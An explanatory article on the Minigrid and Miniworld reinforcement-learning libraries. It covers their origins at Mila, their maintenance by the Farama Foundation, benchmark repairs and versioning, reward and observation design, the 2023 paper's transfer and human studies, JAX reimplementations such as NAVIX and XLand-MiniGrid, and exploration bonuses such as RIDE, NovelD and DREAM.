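# Minigrid and Miniworld: small reinforcement-learning environments for studying exploration, generalization and goals

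## What Minigrid and Miniworld are, and how Farama came to maintain them

Minigrid and Miniworld are open-source Python libraries of small simulated worlds, called environments, for research on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. Minigrid's environments are flat grids of cells that hold walls, doors, keys, balls and boxes. Miniworld's environments are simple three-dimensional rooms, which the program sees as camera images from its own position. Both libraries include ready-made environments and short functions for building new ones.

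Maxime Chevalier-Boisvert began both libraries at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The Farama Foundation, a US nonprofit that looks after reinforcement-learning software, now maintains them. Both were widely used before any academic paper explained their design. When *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) did so, the two repositories already had about 2,400 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub.

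### A key, a door and a goal

In DoorKey, a Minigrid task, a wall with a locked door divides a small room in two. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) describes how the agent must pick up a key, unlock the door and then reach a green goal square.

The agent is the learner that acts in the environment. At each step it receives an observation and chooses an action, such as turning left, moving forward or picking up the object in front of it. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, and learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward. An episode is one run of the task, from reset to success, failure or the step limit.

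DoorKey has a sparse reward, which stays at zero until the agent completes the task, even when it picks up the key or opens the door. The task is also partially observable, meaning the agent sees only part of the environment's state. It sees the cells in front of it, but not a key behind it. Along with the image, the agent receives a mission, a text instruction that here amounts to "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". The layout is usually procedurally generated, meaning a program puts the wall, door, key and starting position in different places for each episode.

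Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues write all of this as a tuple (X, A, O, T, R, Ω, γ), the standard form of a partially observable Markov decision process. X is the set of states. In DoorKey, a state specifies where the agent is, which way it faces, where the key is and whether the door is open. A is the set of actions. The transition function T gives the next state for each state and action, and R gives the reward. The observation function Ω maps each state to an observation in the set O, and different states can produce the same observation. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its value. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards.

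In code, the loop runs through Gymnasium, the standard Python interface between environments and learning algorithms. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe its two central functions in *Gymnasium*. "Reset" puts the environment in an initial state and begins an episode. "Step" carries out one action and returns the new observation, the reward and two signals for whether the episode has ended. These are termination, when the agent reaches a state that ends the task, such as the goal square, and truncation, when time runs out.

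The difference matters to algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that updates the policy in small steps. PPO runs the current policy for a while, estimates how much discounted reward is still to come from each state, and makes an action more likely if it turned out better than that estimate. If the step limit stops an agent in the open doorway with the goal in view, that is truncation, and the algorithm should still use its estimate of the reward to come. If it treats the stop as termination, it will count that future reward as zero and learn to undervalue the doorway. Towers and colleagues note that OpenAI Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced, did not clearly separate the two signals.

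### Origins at Mila

Chevalier-Boisvert had a doctorate in compiler design and had worked on Apple's GPU compiler team before joining Mila in 2017 as a staff member and research assistant. The job came with a free choice of projects. In the 2018 blog post *My new Job in RL & Robotics Research*, Chevalier-Boisvert reported choosing reinforcement learning and robotics, and welcomed the freedom to discuss the work in public.

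The grid library was first called gym-minigrid, after the Gym interface it used. The recommended citation on the old package's Python Package Index page, *MiniGrid (formerly gym-minigrid)*, is to a 2018 work by Chevalier-Boisvert, Lucas Willems and Suman Pal. Willems also co-wrote BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks derived from Minigrid, and the library's early documentation linked to Willems's repository for working training code. A group of environments with moving obstacles came from robot-navigation research outside Mila, at TU Darmstadt and the University of Genoa.

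The citation for gym-miniworld, also dated 2018, lists only Chevalier-Boisvert, who announced the library publicly in January 2019 in another blog post, *MiniWorld* (2019). The post presented it as an alternative to ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooter game Doom. Chevalier-Boisvert also invited bug reports and feature requests, telling readers that they could influence the course of the project.

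Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues write that they designed both libraries mainly for graduate students at Mila, whose projects differed so much that simplicity and ease of customization came before everything else. They kept dependencies on other software to a minimum, since each one can fail to install or break later. The early Minigrid loaded no external image files and ran at up to 5,000 frames per second on a laptop. Miniworld was pure Python, and its package page, now under the Farama Foundation, listed basic graphics and physics too crude for robot arms as drawbacks of the simple design.

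### Why a shared environment needs a maintainer

Other laboratories soon adopted the code. By September 2022 the old Minigrid package page listed forty publications and submissions that used Minigrid or BabyAI, from Mila, Microsoft Research, Meta, Google Brain and many universities. Miniworld's page listed eight. The code they all used was in one person's GitHub account, and packaged releases had become rare. According to the *gym-minigrid* page on piwheels, an index of Python packages, version 1.0.2 came out on 17 December 2020 and 1.0.3 on 4 February 2022, almost fourteen months later. The gap does not prove that work had stopped, because users could still get newer code directly from the repository.

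When the Farama Foundation (2022) announced its launch, it argued against relying on a single owner to maintain a reinforcement-learning environment. It said that a labelled set of images will work with almost any image classifier, whereas an environment is a program. It has to run on the user's operating system and processor, keep up with new versions of Python, be free of bugs and fit the interface of the learning code. That maintenance stops if the only owner loses interest or burns out.

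The usual open-source remedy is a fork, an independent copy that someone else maintains. Farama considers forks undesirable for benchmarks "because everyone needs to use the exact same version of an environment". If one group's copy of DoorKey let the agent see further and another's shortened the step limit, their success rates would differ for reasons unrelated to the learning algorithms, and comparing them would be misleading. Farama proposed a neutral nonprofit to hold the repositories, modeled on the Linux Foundation. The same announcement asked for donations, so Farama had a stake in the conclusion, but its point about comparability is still valid.

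### From OpenAI's Gym to Farama

OpenAI released Gym in 2016 as a collection of tasks with a common interface. According to Farama, OpenAI put few resources into it after that, and by late 2020 nobody maintained it. In early 2021 OpenAI gave control of the repository to the developers of PettingZoo, a similar library for tasks with several agents. The developers found that Gym often would not install. They repaired it, redesigned parts of the interface, and in 2022 continued it under the name Gymnasium.

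Gymnasium is itself a fork of Gym, which seems inconsistent with Farama's objection to forks. Farama explained that, as far as it understood, OpenAI had no plans to develop Gym further, so users would not have to choose between two actively developed libraries. The first Gymnasium release was also identical to the last Gym release except for its name.

Minigrid moved to new maintainers during the same months. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) for the library begin with version 1.1.0 of 10 August 2022, and that entry already directs contributors to the Gym project's chat server. Version 1.2.0, on 9 September, adopted the separate signals for termination and truncation and dropped compatibility with Gym 0.22 to 0.25. Version 2.0.0, on 28 September, switched from Gym to Gymnasium and renamed the package from gym_minigrid to minigrid. Researchers therefore had to edit older training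 scripts to use them with the new releases.

Farama announced itself publicly on 25 October 2022 and listed Minigrid and Miniworld among the environments it had begun to maintain officially. The BabyAI tasks joined Minigrid in version 2.1.0 on 13 November. Miniworld's version 2.0.1, released on 14 February 2023, moved the library to Gymnasium and added automated tests and a documentation website. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2023) call this version "Miniworld Becomes Mature". "Mature" is a formal class in Farama Foundation's *Projects* list for maintained libraries that comply with the foundation's standards, and it includes both Minigrid and Miniworld.

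Farama has explained how it came to maintain Gym, but there is no comparable account for Minigrid and Miniworld, and no known statement by Chevalier-Boisvert gives the reasons for the transfer. Chevalier-Boisvert and Farama continued to work together afterward. Chevalier-Boisvert is first author of the 2023 paper, and four of the eight co-authors list Farama as an affiliation.

### What the repairs changed

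Having a single maintainer only partly keeps results comparable, because repairing a benchmark also changes it. Minigrid 2.2.0, released on 23 March 2023, includes several such repairs.

DoorKey comes in several sizes, but in some earlier versions the environment named DoorKey-6x6 built a 5x5 grid. The outer walls fill the border and a dividing wall fills one column, so the agent had six floor cells plus the door, instead of the intended twelve plus the door. A researcher who compared the 5x5 and 6x6 tasks to see how difficulty grows with size would have compared one task with itself. The release notes do not list the affected versions, so an old result for DoorKey-6x6 could belong to either size.

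The fault in ObstructedMaze was worse for anyone ranking algorithms. In these mazes, balls block the doors, and the agent needs the contents of boxes to get through. The function that placed a blocking ball could put it on top of a box placed earlier, which left some doors impossible to open and some layouts impossible to solve. An agent that failed in one of these layouts looked like a poor explorer, and no algorithm could have reached a perfect score. Farama has not published how often this happened, so the old scores are hard to correct.

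A third fix changed only the documentation, which had listed the reward for success as 1. In the code, that reward shrinks with each step the agent takes. A reader who trusted the documentation would take an average reward of 0.9 to mean that the agent succeeded in nine out of ten episodes, when it could have succeeded in all of them and lost some reward for the steps it took. The same release fixed how the GoToObject task checks whether the agent is next to its target, a check that affects which episodes count as successes.

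Version numbers are the accepted way to keep such changes visible. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), which introduced Gym, promised versioned environments so that results would stay reproducible as the software changed. Gymnasium has kept the convention, and Towers and colleagues state that any change to an environment's behaviour should raise the number at the end of its name. In April 2026, Farama moved Gymnasium's Taxi environment to version 4 because its rain setting had not worked as documented, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026).

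Minigrid has been inconsistent about giving changed environments new version numbers. The repaired ObstructedMaze tasks received new names ending in v1, but the notes on DoorKey-6x6 describe a correction to the v0 environment and mention no new number, so the same name can refer to two different tasks. The standard citations don't identify the version either, since neither the 2018 entry nor the 2023 paper's contains a version number. A random seed, which lets a researcher rebuild the same sequence of layouts, can also give different results in different releases. Miniworld 2.0.1 replaced the library's random-number generator, so a seed from before the change may produce different rooms after it. A paper that reports results in these libraries therefore has to give both the library's release and the environment's full name so that readers can tell which task its agents faced.

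### Releases since 2024

On 17 November 2024, Farama published Minigrid 2.5.0 and, by mistake, published the same code again as 3.0.0, although a change in the first digit normally indicates incompatible changes. The release supported Gymnasium 1.0 and corrected, among other things, the registered configuration of the UnlockPickup task.

Version 3.1.0 followed almost eighteen months later, on 11 May 2026. Farama called it a maintenance release, mainly to support Python 3.13 and 3.14, but it also fixed one of the MultiRoom tasks, in which the agent crosses a chain of rooms. Version 3.2.0 came out in October 2026 and, according to Farama's package page, needs Python 3.11 or later.

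Miniworld has been much less active. Its release notes list only one release, 2.0.1, from February 2023. The Farama Foundation's GitHub listing showed that the Miniworld repository was updated on 8 September 2025, but six of its other repositories had the same date, which suggests routine upkeep across the organisation more than work on Miniworld in particular.

The Farama Foundation has grown to 12 core members and more than 800 contributors, according to its *About* page, but it still asks for donations to pay for full-time engineering. Its *Team* page lists one person, Bolun Dai, as project manager of both Minigrid and Miniworld. Both libraries can now outlast the departure of any one owner, though the day-to-day work may still depend on very few people.

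## How the environments work and what the 2023 paper tested

### One step in Minigrid

At each step, a Minigrid environment returns its observation as a Python dictionary with three named entries: an image, a direction and a mission. The direction is a number from 0 to 3, for right, down, left and up. In the GoToObject task, the mission combines one of six colours with one of three kinds of object, as in "go to the red ball", so only 18 missions are possible. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues point out that an agent can receive such simple instructions as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position of the current mission. More complex instructions need a language model to interpret them.

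By default, the image is a 7×7 array of whole numbers rather than pixels, although the paper describes it as a top-down render of the agent's view. Each cell has three numbers, which Farama Foundation's *Go To Object*, the documentation page for the task, lists as the type of object, its colour and the state of a door. Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* gives the codes. The object code is 2 for a wall, 4 for a door and 5 for a key. The colour code is 4 for yellow and 5 for grey. A door's state is 0 if open, 1 if closed and 2 if locked. A grey wall is therefore (2, 5, 0) and a locked yellow door is (4, 4, 2). A cell outside the agent's sight has the object code 0.

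These codes are labels, but a neural network built for photographs will process them as if they were levels of brightness, with a key (5) halfway between a door (4) and a ball (6). Researchers can change the format with wrappers, short pieces of code that sit between the environment and the agent. Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* includes one that turns the three codes into 20 zeros and ones per cell, two that draw pixels, and one that reveals the whole grid. Agents in two papers that report DoorKey results may therefore have received very different inputs.

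The agent then chooses one of seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door, for example) or done. An action that isn't possible in the current state, such as picking up an object when none is in front of the agent, has no effect. To succeed in GoToObject, the agent has to choose "done" while next to the right object.

Transitions are deterministic by default, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The Dynamic-Obstacles tasks are an exception because their obstacles move during the episode. One wrapper, which works with any task, occasionally replaces the agent's action with a random one. The program also draws a new random layout at reset.

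### The reward for success

An agent that completes the mission receives

1 − 0.9 × (steps used / step limit),

and an agent that fails receives 0. Success after 20 steps with a limit of 100 gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82. Success on the very last step gives 0.1, so a slow success is still better than a failure. In Dynamic-Obstacles, a collision ends the episode with a reward of −1.

Each environment's designer sets the step limit, which affects the score. With a limit of 400 instead of 100, an agent that took the same 20 steps would earn 0.955. Average rewards from tasks with different limits are therefore not comparable, even when the agents behave equally well.

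### Building a grid

A single function, `_gen_grid`, builds the layout. Farama Foundation's *Tutorial on Creating Environments* uses it to make a small environment similar to DoorKey on a 10×10 grid. The function creates an empty grid, puts walls around the edge, and fills column 5 with more wall to make two rooms. It then replaces one cell of that wall with a locked door and puts a key of the same colour in the left-hand room. It also places the goal in the bottom-right corner and the agent in the top-left corner, facing right.

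The shortest solution takes 19 actions: 14 moves, three turns, one pickup and one toggle. The tutorial sets the step limit at four times the square of the grid's size, which is 400 here, so this solution earns a reward of about 0.96.

This layout is the same in every episode because the coordinates are fixed. For procedural generation, the designer replaces them with random draws and must ensure that each result is solvable. If the program sometimes put the key in the right-hand room, behind the door it opens, no agent could succeed in those episodes. The early ObstructedMaze tasks had this kind of fault.

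### Rooms instead of cells

Miniworld replaces the grid with rooms on a flat floor. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues call this "2.5D" because the agent sees a three-dimensional scene, but the world is a floor plan with walls. According to the Farama Foundation's *Design and Customization*, a room can have any convex outline with at least three corners, and openings in the walls serve as doors and windows. Hallways are small rooms with some walls removed. The flat floor lets the library omit much of what a full 3D engine needs, and the program is only a few thousand lines long.

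A Miniworld agent sees a colour image, 80 pixels wide and 60 high, from its own position. The image contains 14,400 numbers, compared with 147 in Minigrid's default array, and none of them identifies an object. The agent has to learn from the pixels that a patch of red is a box, and that the box looks larger as it comes closer. It has Minigrid's seven actions plus "move back". Each action that turns or moves the agent does so by a small fixed amount, whereas a Minigrid agent turns by 90 degrees and moves by a whole cell.

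The function `_gen_world` builds a Miniworld environment. In the Miniworld version of the Farama Foundation's *Tutorial on Creating Environments*, one line adds a rectangular room and another puts a box in it. A few more lines check after every step whether the agent is near the box and, if so, give the reward and end the episode.

Rewards are sparse here too, but the penalty for time can be much smaller than in Minigrid. For a task with four connected rooms, Farama Foundation's *FourRooms* gives the reward for success as 1 − 0.2 × (steps used / step limit). Success after 20 of 100 steps would earn 0.96, and any successful episode earns at least 0.8.

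### Moving a trained agent from the grid to the rooms

Because the two libraries have similar interfaces, researchers can set nearly the same task in both and change only what the agent sees. The 2023 paper used this in two case studies. In the first, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained a PPO agent on a "go to object" task in Minigrid, copied part of its neural network into a new agent, and trained that agent on the matching task in Miniworld. They tested whether it would learn faster than an agent whose weights (the adjustable numbers in its network) started out random.

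The network had four parts. An image encoder turned the observation into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and a mission encoder did the same for the instruction. The actor used the features to choose an action, and the critic used them to estimate future reward. The researchers copied the mission encoder, the actor and the critic in six combinations, but never copied the image encoder. For each combination, they either froze the copied weights or kept training them in Miniworld, which made 12 options.

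Each agent then trained for 200,000 steps in Miniworld. The measure was the area under the curve of reward against training steps, which is larger when an agent learns sooner or reaches a higher reward:

improvement = (area with copied weights − area from random weights) / area from random weights.

The table shows the mean improvement for each option, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Weights copied from Minigrid | Left trainable | Frozen |
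|---|---|---|
| Mission encoder | +0.1% (6.8) | −3.8% (8.4) |
| Actor | −8.9% (14.4) | −4.7% (15.0) |
| Critic | +4.0% (3.2) | +2.8% (2.7) |
| Actor and mission encoder | −20.7% (13.9) | −13.2% (9.6) |
| Critic and mission encoder | +3.2% (2.8) | 0.0% (4.0) |
| Actor, critic and mission encoder | −9.5% (9.2) | −31.0% (16.5) |

The best option, copying only the critic and leaving it trainable, gained 4.0%. That is little more than one standard deviation, and the table does not give the number of training runs behind each average, so the gain could be partly luck. The figure also doesn't count the training the first agent needed in Minigrid. All six options that included the actor did worse on average than starting from scratch. The worst result, −31.0%, came from copying and freezing all three parts, which left only the image encoder free to learn.

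Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues do not explain why the actor transferred so badly. One plausible explanation, which the study did not test, is that the actor had learned to choose actions based on features from the Minigrid image encoder. In Miniworld it received features from a new encoder with random weights, so the actions it selected no longer suited the agent's situation. The actions had also changed, since "move forward" now covered a short distance instead of a whole cell. The critic received the same unfamiliar features, but it does not choose actions. An actor that chooses poorly can keep the agent away from the object, and then the agent rarely gets the reward it could learn from. One could test this explanation by copying an actor from an unrelated task and seeing whether it did just as much harm.

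### Ten people in four rooms

In the second case study, ten unpaid volunteers took the agent's role in FourRooms, where the player has to find a target in one of four rooms while seeing only part of the world. Five played ten episodes in Minigrid and then ten in Miniworld, while the other five played only the ten Miniworld episodes.

To make the players more like an untrained agent, the researchers assigned the three actions (turn left, turn right and move forward) at random to the number keys 1 to 9 and did not tell the players which key did what. The written instructions, in the supplement by Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, contained no description of the target, only an assurance that players would recognize it when they saw it. All ten players needed their first episode to work out the keys. The group that began in Minigrid kept the same keys in Miniworld, which should have given it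 a head start.

The results show no advantage from practising in Minigrid first. Averaging the paper's figures for each player gives a mean reward in Miniworld of about 0.87 for the group that had practised in Minigrid and 0.90 for the group that had not. The means and standard deviations also allow an estimate of how often players failed, because a successful episode gives a reward of at least 0.8. They are consistent with three failures in 50 episodes for the first group and one in 50 for the second. Successful episodes average about 0.92 in both groups, so the whole difference probably comes from the first group's two extra failures.

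Five people in each group are far too few to conclude that practice in Minigrid helps or hurts. The reward formula also makes a benefit harder to detect, because finishing sooner by a tenth of the step limit adds only 0.02 to the reward. The study does show that researchers can use the libraries to collect and visualize data on how people play, which was its stated purpose.

### What simplicity costs

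The case studies also gave evidence that the libraries are easy to adapt. The function that built the "go to object" task took 26 lines of code in Minigrid and 19 in Miniworld, and the whole agent study took between 101 and 138 lines. The study with volunteers took 149 lines and three hours of coding. The programmers already knew the libraries well, though, and a newcomer would need longer.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues say the two main limitations are that the small set of building functions restricts the kinds of worlds users can create, and that Python runs more slowly than game engines written in C++. They also warn that, because the physics is idealized, a learned policy may be unsuitable for the real world without further safeguards.

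The 2023 paper compares Minigrid and Miniworld with other libraries mostly by how much a researcher has to learn before changing anything. It describes Griddly, another library of grid worlds, as faster and with more functions, but harder to understand and customize. ViZDoom can simulate shooting, sound and depth measurements, which Miniworld cannot, but its users describe new scenarios in a special-purpose language. DeepMind Lab, a 3D platform, has an engine written in C and layouts written in Lua. Miniworld's project page, Farama Foundation's *gym miniworld*, describes the library as a simpler alternative to ViZDoom and DeepMind Lab.

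The main drawback of Crafter, a survival game on a grid, is its difficulty. The paper recommends Minigrid for the early development of an algorithm and Crafter once the algorithm is more mature. This is sensible advice, but success in Minigrid shows only that an algorithm can pass the easier test.

The paper includes no timings of these alternatives and no trials of them by outside users, so its case for simplicity relies on design and line counts. That case is strongest for a researcher who needs an unusual task and can train on it in a few hours, and weaker for someone who needs a standard task and billions of training steps.

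### Faster versions of Minigrid

Minigrid's slowness matters more in experiments that need more training steps. In *NAVIX*, Pignatelli, Lange and colleagues (2024) estimate that agents often need between ten million and a billion steps to learn a good policy. They measured about 3,145 steps per second for a PPO agent training in Minigrid. At that rate, ten million steps take 53 minutes and a billion take 3.7 days.

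Much of the time goes into moving data, because Minigrid runs on the computer's main processor while the neural network usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU), and observations and actions have to pass between them at every step. NAVIX reimplements Minigrid in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for GPUs. This lets the environment and the agent run on the same chip, where one instruction can advance thousands of environments together. Minigrid normally starts a separate Python process for each parallel environment, and on a machine with 128 GB of memory it could not run more than 16. NAVIX ran more than two million on the same machine.

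NAVIX was on average more than 45 times as fast as Minigrid with eight environments in parallel and no training. The paper's headline speedup of over 200,000 times comes from a different test, and its calculation is inconsistent. Pignatelli and colleagues trained 2,048 PPO agents at once for a million steps each, which took about 49 seconds. Their printed formula, 2,048 × 1 million / 49, gives 42 million steps per second, but they report 669 million. The extra factor of 16 matches the number of environments per agent. The Minigrid figure doesn't include this factor, and removing it from the NAVIX figure reduces the speedup to about 13,000 times.

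That is still a very large gain, but it applies to training thousands of agents together, and someone training only one would not see a comparable speedup. The speed is most useful for repeating an experiment with many random seeds or comparing many settings of an algorithm.

NAVIX's default rewards differ from Minigrid's, although Pignatelli and colleagues describe it as a drop-in replacement that matches the original's environments, observations and rewards. NAVIX always gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, whereas Minigrid's reward depends on the number of steps taken, which the agent does not observe. Pignatelli and colleagues made the change because most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the current state is enough to determine the reward. In Minigrid, with a limit of 100 steps, reaching the goal from the same neighbouring cell earns 0.91 at step 10 and 0.19 at step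 90. They suggest that this could cast doubt on older Minigrid results. It does make it harder for the critic to estimate future rewards, but both formulas reward success, and the discount factor still gives a NAVIX agent an incentive to finish quickly. The doubt therefore seems greater for exact scores than for whether an agent learned the task.

Minigrid and NAVIX also treat lava differently. Stepping into it ends the episode in both, but the reward is 0 in Minigrid and −1 in NAVIX, so only NAVIX penalizes the agent. NAVIX covers only part of the Minigrid library. It has nine families of tasks, including DoorKey and KeyCorridor, but not MultiRoom, ObstructedMaze or the BabyAI instructions.

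EnvPool, a project that runs many environments in parallel in C++, later produced a more complete reimplementation. EnvPool's *Minigrid* lists all 81 Minigrid tasks and all 96 BabyAI tasks from version 3.0.0, with their missions. It also describes automated tests that compare the tasks' behaviour with the original's, but it doesn't report speeds.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *XLand-MiniGrid*, also used JAX, but to build an environment for meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Minigrid can change the goal from one episode to the next, but its rules stay the same. XLand-MiniGrid changes the rules too, and they are inspired by XLand, an unreleased DeepMind environment. In one task, putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns the two into a red circle, which the agent then has to put next to a green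 circle. The agent does not see the rules and has to discover them over repeated attempts. Some rules are traps that use up a necessary object and make the task unsolvable until the next attempt.

The library looks like Minigrid but is not fully compatible with it. The agent has six actions and lacks Minigrid's "done" action. Each cell has two codes instead of three, because open, closed and locked doors count as different objects. The 38 registered environments include versions of DoorKey, FourRooms and most other Minigrid tasks that do not depend on language. The first release had no lava, moving obstacles or text missions.

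Nikulin and colleagues trained a PPO-based agent at close to a million steps per second on one Nvidia A100 GPU, and at almost six million on several GPUs. With random actions and no learning, the environments ran at tens of millions of steps per second. These speeds depend on the compact cell codes. When the researchers gave the agent rendered images instead, training on a single GPU slowed to about 20,000 steps per second because the images and the larger network filled the GPU's memory.

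This speed makes new kinds of experiment practical. For example, *XLand-100B* (2024) is a large dataset, built with XLand-MiniGrid, for training agents that adapt to new tasks. Nikulin and colleagues trained one agent for a trillion steps, which would take about ten years at the speed measured for Minigrid, but its performance on their most varied set of tasks was still well short of optimal.

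## Exploration with rare rewards, and learning to follow instructions

### Why random action fails

A reinforcement-learning agent begins by acting almost at random and improves by repeating whatever earned reward. If rewards are sparse, this works only when random actions sometimes succeed. The small locked-door environment in Farama's tutorial takes at least 19 actions to solve. An agent that picks uniformly among seven actions has one chance in 7^19, or about 11 quadrillion, of producing any particular sequence of that length. The odds of success are much better than that, because many longer routes also reach the goal within the 400-step limit, but the odds still fall quickly as a task requires more correct actions.

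A chain of rooms has the same problem. Suppose a wandering agent has one chance in ten of getting through each door before time runs out. Ten rooms have nine doors between them, so its chance of reaching the last room is 0.1^9, or one in a billion. At 200 steps per episode and the 3,145 steps per second that Pignatelli and colleagues measured for Minigrid, the agent would take about two years on average to get its first reward. Until then, PPO has no rewards from which to learn which actions are better.

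The one-in-ten figure is an illustration and may be too high. In *RIDE*, Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) put a random agent in a ten-room version of Minigrid's MultiRoom task. The agent explored the whole first room but did not reach the second within 200 steps.

### Bonuses for novelty

One remedy is intrinsic reward, a bonus that the agent gives itself for something like reaching an unfamiliar state. The learning algorithm adds it to the reward from the environment, which researchers call extrinsic:

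total reward = extrinsic reward + ω × intrinsic reward.

The researcher chooses the weight ω. A simple bonus is 1/N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s during training. In a maze that never changes, a cell with 1,000 visits gives a bonus of 0.001 and a cell behind a newly opened door gives a bonus of 1, so the agent learns to open the door.

The bonus stops working when each episode has a new layout. The walls, colours and objects differ every time, so the agent has never visited most of the states it meets. Walking around the first room then earns about as large a bonus as opening a door, so the bonus no longer helps the agent decide where to go.

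Two well-known alternatives replace the count with a prediction error. In random network distillation (RND), one network learns to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. Its error is small for observations like those it has seen before. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards the agent when it fails to predict the results of its own actions. This kind of curiosity has a known "noisy TV" problem. Raileanu and Rocktäschel added a ball to MultiRoom that changed to a random colour whenever the agent took a certain action. The ICM agent did worse than before because it kept earning a bonus for the unpredictable colours.

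### RIDE: a bonus for changing something

Raileanu and Rocktäschel proposed a bonus that depends on how much an action changes the agent's situation, whether or not the situation is new. A network turns each state s into a list of numbers φ(s), and the bonus for moving from one state to the next is

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N_ep(s′).

The numerator is the distance between the two lists. N_ep(s′) counts visits to the new state only in the current episode. Without this denominator, the agent could collect the bonus forever by opening and closing one door. The denominator makes the bonus for the fourth visit to a state half that for the first.

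The distance is useful only if φ ignores irrelevant changes. The researchers therefore trained φ on two side tasks: working out which action led from one state to the next, and predicting the next φ from the current one and the action. Neither task requires φ to record things the agent cannot influence. They also kept the reward from affecting φ, because otherwise the agent could have increased its reward just by making the lists of numbers more different.

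In a seven-room task, the RIDE bonus averaged 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. The RND bonus was about 0.003 for each action. Raileanu and Rocktäschel also trained agents on the bonuses alone, with no extrinsic reward, for 50 million steps in the ten-room task. The table shows the furthest room each agent reached.

| Bonus | Same maze every episode | New maze every episode |
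|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 10th | 10th |
| Visit counts | 9th | 4th |
| RND | 9th | 3rd |
| ICM | 6th | 2nd |

The older methods explored a fixed maze well but lost most of that ability when the maze changed. Similarly, in an ObstructedMaze task, even an agent with no exploration bonus learned to solve a maze that stayed the same, but it failed when each episode had a new maze.

### NovelD: a bonus for crossing into new territory

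Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, returned to visit counts but rewarded the difference between two consecutive states. They later renamed the method NovelD. Its bonus is

max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0), paid only on the first visit to s′ in an episode.

If an agent leaves a cell with 1,000 visits and walks down a corridor of ten cells, entering each for the first time, plain counts give a reward of 1 for each cell, or 10 in total. NovelD gives 1 − 0.001 = 0.999 for the first cell and 1 − 1 = 0 for each of the others. For a corridor of three cells, plain counts give only 3, while NovelD still gives 0.999. NovelD therefore removes the preference for longer corridors that plain counts create. An agent with that preference may train on the longest corridor for so long that it forgets how to enter the others.

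The "max" prevents a penalty for returning to familiar areas. Without the first-visit rule, the agent could then step back and forth to collect the same bonus repeatedly. Exact counts would still fail in new layouts, so Zhang and colleagues estimated 1/N with RND's prediction error, which is similar for similar observations. They used exact counts only within an episode.

NovelD solved all 12 of the hard Minigrid tasks it was tested on, which came from the MultiRoom, KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze families, with 120 million training steps for each. RIDE solved six and earned no reward on the other six. In one of the larger KeyCorridor tasks, where the agent has to search rooms for a key, NovelD averaged a reward of 0.94 and all five comparison methods scored 0. In the 12-room MultiRoom task, NovelD and RIDE both scored 0.65. The reward shrinks as the agent takes more steps, so an agent that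 always succeeded would score 0.65 by using about 39% of the allowed steps.

Some of the comparisons are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one rival, AMIGo, does better with 500 million steps. The ObstructedMaze results also predate Farama's 2023 repair, so some of the layouts may have been unsolvable. The two papers also report different results for the same baseline. Raileanu and Rocktäschel reported that an agent without any bonus failed to learn any of their Minigrid tasks, including KeyCorridorS3R3. Zhang and colleagues reported 0.91 for the same algorithm on that task and did not explain the difference.

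The papers also disagree about whether the bonus should fade. RIDE presents its lasting bonus, which comes from restarting the count in each episode, as an advantage because the agent never stops exploring. Zhang and colleagues object that a permanent bonus for opening doors can pull the final policy away from the task. Both effects are plausible, since a lasting bonus helps the agent until it finds the goal and then distracts it to a degree that depends on ω.

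These results are from 2020, but *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* still classed MultiRoom as hard in 2025. It noted that agents can solve the task with a curriculum that gradually adds rooms. A curriculum makes early success likely, so the agent may not need an exploration bonus, but the tasks must be in a useful order. The paper studies ways to automate that ordering.

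### Exploring for information

A novelty bonus helps an agent find a reward, but sometimes the agent must first find information that earns no reward by itself. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) built a 3D task of this kind in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, and it later became one of Miniworld's ready-made environments. The agent's goal specifies the shape of the object to collect, either a key or a block. A sign behind a barrier gives the object's colour with the word "blue", "red" or "green". The agent receives a reward of 1 for collecting the right object, −1 for collecting the wrong one, and 0 for anything else.

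The agent gets one episode to explore and a second in which its reward counts. If it knows the shape but guesses among three colours, its expected reward is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so avoiding every object is better than guessing. Reading the sign would raise the reward to 1, but only if the agent already knows how to use the word. An untrained agent gains nothing from reading the sign, so it never learns to look at it, and therefore never learns to use the word. Liu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

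Their method, DREAM, trains the two skills separately. During training, each version of the task has an identification number. One policy receives a coded form of that number and learns to collect the right object. A penalty on the amount of information in the code removes whatever this policy doesn't need, which should leave little more than the colour. A second policy learns to explore. At each step, its reward is the improvement in a decoder's prediction of the code, minus a small time penalty, so it is rewarded as soon as it sees the sign. In the final test there is no identification number, so the first policy uses what the decoder predicts from the exploration episode.

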